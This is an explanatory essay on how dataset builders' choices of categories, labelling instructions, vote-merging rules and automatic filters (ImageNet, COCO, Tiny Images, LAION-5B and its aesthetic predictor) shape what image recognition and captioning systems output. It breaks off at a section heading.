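# How the choices of dataset builders put one viewpoint into image recognition and captioning

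## How an image dataset is made and where a viewpoint enters

Image recognition is the automatic naming of what a picture shows, and image captioning is the automatic writing of a sentence about it. Photo search, content moderation and screen readers for blind people rely on one or the other. These systems learn what a dog or a wedding looks like from a dataset, a collection of pictures that people have already named or described, rather than from a programmer's description. The dataset's builders are the people who design it, pay for it, or write its labelling instructions and its automatic rules for discarding pictures. Labellers and caption writers do most of the naming and describing. Labellers assign categories to pictures under a builder's instructions, and caption writers describe each picture in a sentence. All of these people have habits, tastes and a native language, and how much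 those affect the finished systems' output is an empirical question.

### How the systems learn

A recognition system chooses from a category list, a fixed set of names. Suppose the list holds only "mug" and "bowl", and the dataset labels a photo "mug". That label is the ground truth, the answer that training and testing treat as correct. The model turns the photo's pixels into a probability for each name, say 0.6 for "mug" and 0.4 for "bowl". The usual formula for scoring the model's error, cross-entropy, takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the ground-truth label. Here the score is −log 0.6, about 0.51, and it would be zero if the model put probability 1 on "mug". The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this score, repeating this over the whole dataset many times.

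Builders set some pictures aside for testing. As Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna explain in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), training data is used to fit the model, and testing data is used to estimate how well it will do on pictures it wasn't fitted to. The model is therefore both trained to match the ground truth and scored against it.

A captioning system usually builds a sentence one word at a time. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and in training it is penalized more the less probability it gave to the word the caption writer used. The model therefore learns what caption writers tend to mention about a given kind of picture, what they leave out, and which words they use.

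CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, does not use a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each pair is a picture and the text that accompanied it, often the alt text that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. One network converts the picture into a long list of numbers and another converts the text into a list of the same length, so a simple calculation can score how well the two match. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the training task was to pick the text that belonged to a given picture from 32,768 snippets. The team first tried training the model to write the text itself, but found matching 4 to 10 times more efficient.

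A user of CLIP can sort dogs from cats by typing "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and taking whichever text scores higher for each picture. The user now writes the category list, but the associations between words and pictures still come from the 400 million pairs that somebody selected. How pairs are selected also matters for many vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text, because they contain an image network trained in the same way.

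### The steps of building a dataset

Dataset builders first decide what will count as an answer. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that became the standard test of object recognition, had 1,000 categories and one ground-truth label per picture, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The builders could have asked for everything in view, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues did in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) when they relabelled the challenge's 50,000 validation pictures. They found that a third of the pictures show objects from several categories. One photo with the single label "computer mouse" also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a sweatshirt and a window shade. The search query used to find a picture typically determined which object was labelled, and that object was often not the most prominent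 one.

Dataset builders next choose where to look for images and what to search for. ImageNet's builders queried image search engines with words from WordNet, an English dictionary database that groups words by meaning, and with translations of those words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. For Microsoft COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car". They wanted cluttered scenes, and a search for "dog" alone tends to return large dogs in the middle of the frame.

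The builders then choose the categories. COCO's builders gathered 272 candidate names, partly by asking children aged 4 to 8 to name everything they saw around them. The co-authors scored each name from 1 to 5 for how common, useful and varied the objects were, and ended with 91. Different co-authors would have scored them somewhat differently. In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge replaced 90 of their categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, which brought dog breeds to 120 of the 1,000 categories. Breads or musical instruments would have tested fine distinctions too. For a related contest, the organisers removed hay, barbershop and poncho by hand because they did not feel these categories suited the task.

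Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an illustrated essay from 2022, makes the same point with two accurate sets of labels for one photo of the Seattle skyline. One set includes "building" and "tree", while the other labels the same regions "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal".

CLIP's users can measure how much the list of labels matters because they can change it without changing the model. OpenAI gave CLIP photos of faces and a list that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP labeled people aged 20 or under with one of the offensive terms about 32.3% of the time. When OpenAI added "child" to the list and kept the same photos and model, the rate dropped to about 8.7%.

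Dataset builders choose the labellers, their instructions and even the layout of the screen. For ImageNet, workers on the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk marked whether each picture fitted a category's definition, which was shown beside it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead had labellers choose among several candidate names for each object. *Places* (2016), a dataset of scenes, set the default answer to "No" because its builders expected more than half of the downloaded pictures to be wrong. A labeller therefore had to change the answer to include a picture. A default of "Yes" would probably have let in more doubtful pictures.

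When several teams relabel the same pictures, their results vary with their instructions. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) asked labellers to confirm a name only if they were 95% sure of it, and found several valid labels on 14.9% of the ImageNet validation pictures. Volkov and colleagues, who began by asking for every visible object, found several on 33.3%. Other teams, some working on only part of the set, found between 11.0% and 21.6%. Error rates vary too. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures from their challenge and found 5 wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the labels wrong in the validation set, which came from the same collection effort. Their annotators rewrote misleading category definitions and consulted wildlife databases to separate look-alike species of snake. Much of the gap probably comes from this difference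 in what the checkers were looking for, though nobody has measured exactly how much.

Caption writers get instructions as well. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), by Chen, Fang and colleagues, reproduces the ones used for COCO. Writers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details, proper names, and guesses about what happened before or after. The instructions did not define "important", so each writer decided what counted. *Collecting Image Description Datasets using Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a project that told its writers that a good description is one that others would also give. Such an instruction discourages personal quirks, but it also requires writers to guess what is normal, and this project accepted only people in the United States.

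Dataset builders also choose who labels the images. The seven annotators of Volkov and colleagues came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and the team acknowledges that the annotators had to study categories such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world, from online material. Increasingly, labellers only check labels that a machine has proposed. Munir, Mah and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers on labelling for *The Consensus Trap* (2026), report that people more readily confirm a plausible machine suggestion than make the effort to disagree with it.

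When several people label one picture, the builder needs a rule for merging their answers. ImageNet's rule was a "convincing majority", with more voters for harder categories: five might be necessary for a Burmese cat, and far fewer for a cat. COCO's rule at the corresponding stage was that a category counted as present if any one of eight workers marked it. Take an object that each worker would mark with probability 0.3. Under COCO's rule it enters the data with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Had the builders demanded five votes out of eight, the figure would be 6%. (COCO's later stages removed objects that turned out not to be there, so the rule was less lax than it looks.)

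Builders usually filter last, using a rule or a model to select automatically which pictures to keep. Radford and colleagues started with YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr items, and kept only the photos with a title or description in English, which left about 15 million. Requiring Portuguese or Japanese instead would have left a different set of photos. Other builders filter for beauty, using a model trained on ratings from a small number of people.

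### How a divided public becomes one answer

Merging deserves a closer look, because it can turn a difference of opinion into a fact. Suppose that 70% of all possible labellers would call a certain kind of picture A and 30% would call it B. For each picture the builder draws five labellers at random and keeps the majority's answer. A wins if three, four or five of them choose it:

P(A wins) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

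Although 30% of the public prefers the name B, only 16% of the ground-truth labels are B. If nothing visible separates the pictures labeled A from those labeled B, a model trained on these labels minimizes its average penalty by giving A a probability of 0.84 every time. A classifier that outputs the more likely name then outputs A for every picture.

Hiring more labellers from the same public makes the vote more lopsided. With 25 voters per picture, A wins 98% of the time. Hiring only one per picture would preserve the 70–30 split in the data, but the classifier would still output A every time, since A remains the likelier name. So the vote distorts the model's probabilities, and reporting only the top name keeps the other name out of the output entirely.

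The result also depends on whom the builder recruits. If the five labellers come from a group in which only 40% would choose A, then A wins the vote on 32% of pictures and the classifier outputs B for every picture, even though the public is as divided as before. When opinion is almost evenly split, a modest change in recruitment can reverse the classifier's output.

Testing will not reveal any of this if the test labels come from the same procedure. In the original example, the classifier scores 84%, but a randomly chosen member of the public would agree with it only 70% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on labels for hateful text, cites earlier research which found that, in practice, standard scores overstate performance on subjective tasks because they compare the model with merged labels rather than with individual people.

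*Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes majority voting as the most common way to merge labels. The winning label is stored as a "hard label", which is a 0 or 1 in a two-way task. Sirotkina, in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), notes that changing one line of code lets a model train on the vote shares instead, and that the habit of majority voting persists largely because labelling platforms developed around single answers. Majority voting assumes that disagreement is noise, which enough votes will cancel. That is doubtful for text at least, because *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) points to work on sentence meaning in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

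The 70–30 split is invented, and it greatly overstates how much people disagree about many objects. Sirotkina observes that people agree much more about what a picture contains than about how to evaluate it. If 98% of labellers would say "elephant", a vote of five will almost always produce "elephant", and almost nobody's view is lost. The mechanism matters mainly where people differ more: on borderline categories, on what to mention, and on what is beautiful or important.

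### Three things called bias, and what a viewpoint is

Critics and defenders of a dataset often misunderstand each other because "bias" can refer to three kinds of unevenness. The first exists in the world, where India has more people than Belgium, so a perfectly even survey of the planet would contain more Indian weddings than Belgian ones. The second exists in the source, since the web holds more photographs of some places and occasions than their share of the world would suggest. The builder adds the third, which is the difference between the finished dataset and a random sample from the same source.

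With ImageNet, it takes some effort to separate the web's influence from the builders'. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis that found 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Population doesn't explain those figures, since China and India are the two most populous countries. The paper also cites a comparison of search languages, which found that Hindi queries would have produced a very different-looking dataset, for "wedding" and even for "spice". The web was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the query language, which the builders chose. But the builders did include Chinese queries, and China's share was still about 1%. That suggests that the web, or what search engines returned from it, accounts for a good part of the gap.

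A builder's viewpoint can enter a dataset only through what the builder adds. A viewpoint is a consistent pattern in what someone includes, names, mentions or prefers that not everyone would share, so a labeller who hits the wrong key once has only made an error. The pattern can belong to one person, such as a caption writer who mentions clothing in every description, or to a small group, such as the researchers who built COCO when they agree on which objects are useful. It may belong to a culture when nearly everyone involved in a dataset considers a poncho marginal and a Labrador central.

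The levels matter because merging labels by vote affects each one differently. A vote among five labellers usually removes one person's quirk, but not a habit that all five share. Volkov and colleagues criticize crowdsourcing in general on these grounds, arguing that voting reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. Voting also has no effect on earlier decisions. For example, labellers could not vote for a category that the builders had left off the list.

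### Is any dataset neutral?

The well-known theoretical argument that every dataset carries a viewpoint goes back to Donna Haraway, a scholar of science and feminism. She argued in 1988 that all knowledge is situated, meaning that people know things from a particular position, and an account that seems to come from nowhere only conceals its author's position. Raji and colleagues cite Haraway, among others, for their statement that "there is no neutral or universal dataset". Anyone describing something has to choose some features and leave out others, and those choices reflect the person's purpose and position. Scheuerman and colleagues studied the documentation of 113 computer vision datasets and concluded that the field values impartiality and that builders rarely state their own position. In their view, documentation that leaves out the builders' values implies the "view from nowhere" that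 Haraway rejected.

Even if every image dataset carries a viewpoint, we still need to find out whose viewpoint a particular dataset carries, how strong it is, and whether a model would behave differently if someone else had built the dataset. The general claim applies equally to a set of handwritten digits, which almost everyone would label the same way, and to a set of faces sorted by attractiveness.

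The objection is a good one, but it does not make the argument useless. Raji and colleagues used the argument against the specific claim that benchmarks such as ImageNet measure visual ability in general, and showing that the dataset has limits is enough to refute that claim. To show that a particular system repeats a particular viewpoint, three claims must also be true, and each could turn out to be false.

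1. Builders with different viewpoints choose differently. This fails where cost or convention settles the matter. COCO's builders kept every category from an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, for the sake of compatibility, and a team with quite other tastes might have done the same. The evidence here consists of records, interviews and comparisons of people who faced the same decision.
2. The choices leave a measurable mark on the data. This fails if the alternatives would have produced nearly the same collection. The evidence comes from audits, systematic counts of what a dataset contains. The spread from 11.0% to 33.3% in the relabelling of ImageNet is a mark of this kind.
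3. The mark reaches the system's output. This fails if a model gives the same answers whichever version of the data it learned from, for instance because millions of other examples swamp the difference. The cleanest test is to train the same model twice and change only the choice in question. OpenAI's result with the word "child" is suggestive, but it concerns a list that a user supplies afterwards, and the training data stayed as it was.

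The links also have to hold for the same choice. Evidence that COCO's co-authors voted according to their tastes, and that changing the pictures in another dataset altered another model, would not show that those tastes affected any model's output.

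## What records and interviews show about the builders' choices

Dataset builders publish papers, project pages and occasionally apologies, and researchers have interviewed some of them. These sources are the best evidence on the first link, whether builders with different viewpoints choose differently, because they can show why builders made their choices. Finding out what a model does with a new picture requires testing the model.

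### How ImageNet got its categories

ImageNet's builders took their categories from the nouns of WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton University had begun compiling by hand in 1985. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), whose team included some of ImageNet's original developers, tell this history in *Towards Fairer Datasets* as part of a review of the dataset.

The builders' searches returned more than 160 million candidate pictures. Search engines in 2009 mostly matched a query against captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was correct. More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the correct pictures. By 2011 the dataset held about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

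Most research used only the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, and just three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full dataset had 2,832 categories for people, which contained about 8% of its pictures.

### The categories for people

Those 2,832 categories got little public attention until 2019, when Crawford and Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on the politics of training data. They found photos of a child in sunglasses in a category whose names include "failure" and "loser", and of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Other categories had names that were racist slurs, or diagnoses such as "schizophrenic". ImageNet's hierarchy, inherited from WordNet, placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist".

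Crawford and Paglen argue that politics enters a dataset at every level: the hierarchy, the single category and the individual labelled picture. Their examples make a good case that it enters through the categories. Nothing in a photo shows that a child is a failure, so the label has to come from somebody's judgement, though it is less obvious whose. WordNet's compilers recorded insults because English speakers use them, and a dictionary that lists an insult is only describing the language. The problem began when ImageNet's builders turned such entries into labels for photographs of strangers.

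In 2009 the builders tried to exclude slurs by removing every category whose WordNet definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This method depended on WordNet's compilers having marked the offensive words, and they had missed many.

Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photo of themselves and see how a model labelled it. The model often gave labels from the offensive categories. Crawford and Paglen had trained it only on the categories for people, and they say openly that they wanted to show what problematic training data does. The site proved that a model can learn and repeat these labels, but it did not show whether any product in use had done so.

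### The builders' own review

Yang and colleagues began their review in September 2018, before the essay appeared, and in January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the challenge's 1,000 categories. Twelve graduate students from four countries, all in one university department, read the names of all 2,832 categories for people and flagged the unsafe ones. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), the team classed 438 categories as offensive in any context and 1,155 as sensitive, meaning they could offend if applied wrongly.

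That left 1,239 categories. The team asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how easy it was to form a mental image of each, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and set the threshold at an average of 4.

| Result of the review | Categories | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | orphan, Zen Buddhist |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | epidemiologist, vegetarian |
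| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | beekeeper, trumpeter |

The builders concluded that 94% of their categories for people were unfit for training a recognition system, a larger admission than most dataset records contain.

A category that is hard to picture does less obvious harm than a slur. Most people from the Bahamas look like anyone else in a photo, but for the category "Bahamian" the search engines returned the most distinctive results, which showed people in traditional costume. The workers agreed only on those pictures, so the rule requiring agreement excluded the rest. A model trained on this category would learn that Bahamians wear costumes, even if nobody involved believed it. Some of what looks like a builder's viewpoint may therefore be a by-product of the procedure.

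Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on the easy-to-picture ones and 53.0% on the others. One exception was "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. Raters found it hard to picture, yet the classifier scored 89% on it. The search engines had returned mostly ancient artefacts, and some workers had accepted them without reading the definition properly. The classifier had learned to recognise old objects, and its answers were marked correct because the test pictures contained the same mistake.

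The review reflected the raters' own viewpoint. It measured whether they had a ready mental picture of a word, even if that picture was a stereotype. Workers gave "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, an average of 1.70, and "peasant" 3.36. The team attributes the gap to unfamiliarity, and raters from the Highlands would presumably have scored "cotter" higher. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, although a photo cannot show whether a girl is somebody's daughter. "Bridegroom" also got 5.0, and the team calls the imagery it arouses "highly culturally-biased".

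In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the cleaned version released in 2021. They object that the review never defined "safe" or said for whom. They also found that "rapper" contained only pictures of Black men and that every "president" was a president of the United States. The dataset still held 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories under other names, including some relabeled from "cover girl" to "G-string". Crawford co-wrote the original critique and is hardly neutral, but anyone with the dataset can check these counts.

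The cleaning had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford looked up the training data of 65 models in a popular software library and found that only one was trained on the cleaned version. Sixty-two were trained on versions with the original categories for people, and many of those versions came from internal copies at Google and Microsoft.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman withdrew another dataset built on WordNet, 80 Million Tiny Images, after a review. They had created it in 2006. Fox News reported from their letter of withdrawal that they copied 53,464 nouns directly from WordNet and downloaded pictures for each from search engines. They stored every picture at 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a small icon.

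Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited large image collections in *Large Datasets* and found slurs among the category names of Tiny Images. The Register, a technology news site, alerted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which took the dataset offline. The builders apologised in a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020). They blamed an automated procedure that relied on WordNet's nouns, and said the pictures were too many and too small to check by eye. The university asked researchers to delete their copies.

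The Tiny Images builders blamed a procedure in their apology. That explanation fits the facts, although people who apologise have reason to give it. ImageNet's builders started from the same dictionary, but they removed the entries it marked as offensive and paid people to check the pictures. The Tiny Images builders apparently did neither. The teams' different choices about how much to check produced different datasets, but nothing in the record suggests that they disagreed about slurs.

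### Politics or convenience

Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, searched the papers that introduced six well-known datasets for the reasons behind their category lists, and found few principles. The builders of Caltech 101, an early dataset of 101 categories, picked them by flipping through a dictionary. For its successor, Caltech 256, the builders started with 304 candidates and dropped 48 because they could not find enough good pictures. They kept Cartman, a character from the cartoon *South Park*, probably because the web had so many pictures of him. The builders of Google's Open Images had nearly 20,000 labels. For locating objects within a picture, they chose the 600 that they "deemed important" and could draw a box around.

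Smits and Wevers conclude that the supply of pictures, the builders' intended uses and how easily a thing could be put into words determined what went into most of the category lists. They think Crawford and Paglen give too much weight to political intention and too little to chaos. They also argue that ImageNet's categories for people hardly mattered, since almost no model trained on ImageNet would use them.

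The survey by Luccioni and Crawford weakens that last argument but doesn't entirely refute it. The models they examined had been trained on the long list, but developers commonly train a model on a large dataset first and then adapt it to a different category list. After that, the model can no longer output the label "snob". Only an experiment could settle whether the earlier training still affects its other outputs.

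*Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) makes a different complaint, that Crawford and Paglen treat very different datasets as one kind of thing. The datasets differ in purpose, terms of use and whether the people shown gave informed consent. One of them, JAFFE, consists of photographs of ten Japanese women posing seven facial expressions for researchers in the 1990s. Crawford and Paglen also object to JAFFE, mainly on the grounds that a posed face need not reveal an emotion. But the insults in ImageNet came from a dictionary and a web search, so they are not evidence about a dataset such as JAFFE that used neither.

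Builders who choose carelessly can still give their lists a viewpoint if they all lean the same way. Choosing whatever is plentiful online has this effect, while opening a dictionary at random produces lists that differ in no consistent direction. The pictures in PASCAL VOC, COCO and Open Images all came from Flickr, whose popularity peaked years ago. Smits and Wevers point out that this ties the datasets to a period, and that "iPod" appears in the category lists of three of the six datasets.

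PASCAL VOC's builders called their Flickr photos "very unbiased" because no computer vision researcher had taken or selected them. That does keep out the researchers' taste in photographs, but the photos still reflect the taste of Flickr's users.

### What builders leave out of their papers

Scheuerman and colleagues, whose study of 113 datasets came up earlier in connection with neutrality, examined far more cases in less detail. They drew papers at random from a collection of 50,694, noted which datasets those papers used, and followed references to others until they had 487. From these they took the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a sample of 100 more. Of the 113, 47 were datasets of faces, 25 were of bodies, and 41 had nothing to do with the human body. The team recorded 95 facts about each dataset, such as who had labelled it. They also collected every statement in which the builders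 called something important or desirable, and grouped these by theme.

They also concluded that builders prize efficiency over care, universal coverage over fitness for a particular place or use, and work on models over work on data. The counts partly support this. Of 63 papers whose data people had labelled by hand, only five gave any demographic information about the labellers, and only four said whether the labellers were paid. One of the five described CAFE, a collection of children's facial expressions, and reported that the 100 student labellers were 30% White, 27% Asian, 17% African American and 17% Latino. Readers can therefore consider whether a different mix of students would have interpreted the faces differently, but most of the papers don't give enough information to do this.

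The counts are more reliable than the interpretation. A builder may have thought hard about who should label the pictures, then cut that paragraph to fit a page limit. One author did most of the coding, and the team chose to check samples of each other's work rather than calculate how often coders agreed. They acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

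Even if the interpretation is right, it gives little support to the first link. It suggests that builders across the field share a viewpoint about how to make a dataset. If they do, ImageNet might have turned out much the same if another laboratory had taken it over in 2009, and a clearly different dataset would have required builders from outside the profession.

### What builders say in interviews

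For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets of images, language or both. The interviews, held between November 2023 and March 2024, let them ask about what papers omit. They chose only people who had tried to make at least one dataset fair, so the group was probably more alert to these problems than most builders.

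Some of the dataset builders interviewed had used categories they did not believe in. Two pointed out that the usual division of medical data into male and female erases many people, and the interviewers report that participants felt compelled to use inadequate categories anyway. Another had treated Asia as a single category despite calling it "very heterogenous". One wanted to include languages besides Spanish and Arabic but had no training data for them.

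These accounts are evidence against the first link, at least for the choices they describe. The builders disagreed with the convention but followed it because of time, data and the habits of their field. However, people tend to blame circumstances for decisions they regret, and the interviewers had no independent record to check the accounts against.

Other interview answers support the link. One participant said that fairness research often concentrates on gender and race, but that race does not work the same way in a South Asian country as in America. A builder with that view would presumably choose different categories, given the means. Several participants doubted the usual ways of merging labels, and one said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. But reviewers may ask how often labellers agreed and treat low agreement as a sign of poor data,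 so a builder who wants to keep disagreement in the labels risks having the paper rejected.

### Whose viewpoint a label carries

When a label looks prejudiced, critics tend to blame either the person who applied it or the client who wrote the instructions. The Art Newspaper's report on ImageNet blamed the labellers, describing the prejudices of low-paid crowd workers as "inevitably reflected" in the resulting system. Yang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the hard-to-picture categories merely demonstrate "annotators' bias". They note that people who are asked whether a picture shows something tend to say yes, especially when the picture fits a stereotype.

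One builder, whose project labelled architectural styles from around the world, told Zhao and colleagues that people from the culture in question gave much better labels. Another said that crowd workers regularly bring gender bias into datasets. Translators can also affect the instructions that labellers follow. A builder who needed instructions in Spanish admitted leaving some of the choices to the translators.

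The argument that builders are responsible for a dataset's viewpoint starts from how little labellers may decide. ImageNet's workers could not have chosen the word "loser" for a child's photo, because the builders supplied the labels and the workers could only say whether each one fitted. An early project called LabelMe had let people choose which parts of a picture to label and what to call them, but later builders took that freedom away. PASCAL VOC's organisers checked every annotation themselves, and COCO's builders threw out work from labellers they judged to be bad. Scheuerman and colleagues interpret such checks as a way of making the labellers' worldview match the builder's. Smits and Wevers go further and say that the work trains people to see like machines.

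How far a check suppresses the labeller's viewpoint depends on its questions. In the ImageNet review, the team mixed 20 test questions into the ratings of mental images, but the answers were so obvious, half a clear 5 and half a clear 1, that the questions would catch careless workers and hardly anyone else.

The team's other check was stricter. Workers had to mark the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in photos, and the team compared some of their answers with its own. The score was the number of labels that both had chosen, divided by the number that either had chosen:

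score = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Here A is the worker's set of labels and G is the team's. Suppose the team has marked a photo "dark, female, adult". A worker who answers "medium, female, adult" matches the team on two of the four distinct labels used between them and scores 0.5. A worker who also puts the woman in the over-40 group matches on one of five and scores 0.2. The team discarded all the answers of anyone who averaged below 0.5. A worker could therefore disagree with the team about skin colour on every such photo and still be kept, but a worker who also disagreed about age each time would have all their answers discarded, even if they were consistent and sincere.

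Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because clients choose the available words and labellers decide, with more or less freedom depending on the task, which pictures those words apply to. ImageNet's insulting labels came from WordNet and the builders who adopted it. The pictures of Bahamians in costume resulted more from the search engines and from what the workers could agree on. Separating the two influences properly would take an experiment in which several groups of labellers each worked under several sets of instructions, because interviews and documents can't separate them.

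Dataset builders often can't find out whose viewpoint their labels reflect. Firms that supply labellers may refuse to reveal who the labellers are or where they are. One builder told Zhao and colleagues in an interview that some personal questions might be illegal to ask in certain countries. Another could not find out exactly what the labellers earned.

Machine labelling adds more steps between a dataset and the people whose views shaped it. Google's researchers labelled the 9 million Flickr photos in Open Images using a classifier they had trained on JFT, an internal Google dataset of 300 million pictures. JFT's labels came from another algorithm, which combined signals from web pages with user feedback. Some of the viewpoint in Open Images may therefore predate its instructions and come from people who never knew they were labelling anything.

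## Automatic filters trained on a few people's taste

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores pictures for beauty, is much better documented than JFT, whose labels nobody outside Google can trace back to the people behind them. Dataset builders use the predictor's scores to decide which pictures go into a training set. The ratings it learned from are public, and its designer, Christoph Schuhmann, explained his choices in a video. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used these sources to reconstruct the predictor's history, then tested which pictures it scores highly. Schuhmann is a German high school teacher who in 2021 founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. He built the predictor to rank pictures from LAION-5B, a collection that an earlier filter had narrowed.

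### The match score behind LAION-5B

LAION released LAION-5B in 2022. It holds about 5.86 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION's developers collected pictures that had alt text and used CLIP, or a multilingual version of it, to score how well each picture matched its text. If we treat CLIP's list of numbers for the picture, x, and its list for the text, y, as arrows in space, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

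score = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

*Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp, 2024) reports that the minimum score for a pair was 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language of its text. Only 22,645 pairs scored above 0.5, and 16% were within 0.01 of the minimum. Raising the minimum by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs.

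That number shows how strongly the dataset's size depends on a small technical setting, but it doesn't show that the contents would have changed in character. If the pairs near the cut-off resemble the rest, a model trained without them would learn much the same things. But Buschek and Thorp found that pairs at the other end of the scale, above 0.46, were mostly pictures of text whose alt text repeated the same words, so a much higher threshold would have produced a very odd collection. A shift of 0.01 would presumably have moved the dataset only slightly in that direction.

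CLIP computes the score from what the pictures contain, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they write that the contents play no role in deciding which pictures stay. But no person looked at the pictures, and the developers did not pick subjects. They set the threshold by training a model on samples from Common Crawl and checking it against benchmarks such as ImageNet. Older choices can still affect the filter, because CLIP gives high scores to the kinds of match found in its training data, 400 million pairs that OpenAI has not disclosed, and ImageNet's category list helped to decide what counted as a good result. The alt text also reflects the purposes of the people who wrote it. Sellers on the shopping platform Shopify, which supplied 140 million pairs, often write it to rank higher in search results. Any viewpoint in this filter therefore comes from a large and mixed group, and one person's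 taste would be hard to find in it.

### How the aesthetic predictor works

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the predictor as an estimate of how people would rate a picture if someone asked how much they liked it, from 1 to 10. It works only from the 768 numbers that CLIP produces for the picture. The code has five layers, but each of them just multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Five such layers in a row reduce to a single weighted sum:

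score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b to make the average squared difference between the score and the human rating small. The model then uses the same 769 numbers to score a wedding portrait, a company logo and an abstract painting.

Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of rated pictures. Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) is a set of photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where hobby photographers enter competitions and score each other's work. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions consists of AI-generated pictures, which volunteers made and rated through a bot on the chat platform Discord. LAION-Logos is a set of logos that LAION volunteers rated, and Schuhmann added it to improve the scoring of pictures that contain text. Taylor and colleagues give these figures:

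| Training set | Pictures | Raters | Mean ratings per picture | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | members of dpchallenge.com | 210.1 | 201 |
| Simulacra | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.48 | 1 |

Other accounts give different sizes. Buschek and Thorp treat 176,000 as the number of top-scoring Simulacra pictures, but Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, gives over 176,000 as the number of ratings, in a collection of more than 238,000 pictures. Biderman's figure agrees with the table, where 146,372 pictures with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings. For the logos, Schuhmann's announcement gives 15,000, while his dataset page, *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, lists about 26,700 rows. The set may have grown after he trained the predictor. Either way, logos are a small share of the training pictures,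 4% on the lower figure and 6% on the higher.

Schuhmann made several decisions by eye. Some of the more complex models he tried predicted the human ratings slightly better, but he chose the linear one because he thought it picked out the most appealing pictures from LAION-5B. He explains in the video that he included each of the three datasets once because that was best according to his "subjective taste". He asked for volunteers to improve the predictor and admitted that he could no longer find some of his code. Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

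Schuhmann then scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pairs with English captions and published subsets at several cut-offs. About 1.2 billion pairs scored 4.5 or higher, 600 million reached 5, 12 million reached 6, and 625,000, or roughly one in 3,800, reached 6.5. The team behind Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, trained its first version on the subset that scored 5 or higher.

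The meaning of these scores depends on the model that produced them. Schuhmann had trained an earlier version of the predictor on only 5,000 rated pictures, and according to LAION that version scored 120 million pictures above 7.

### One man's taste, or a crowd's

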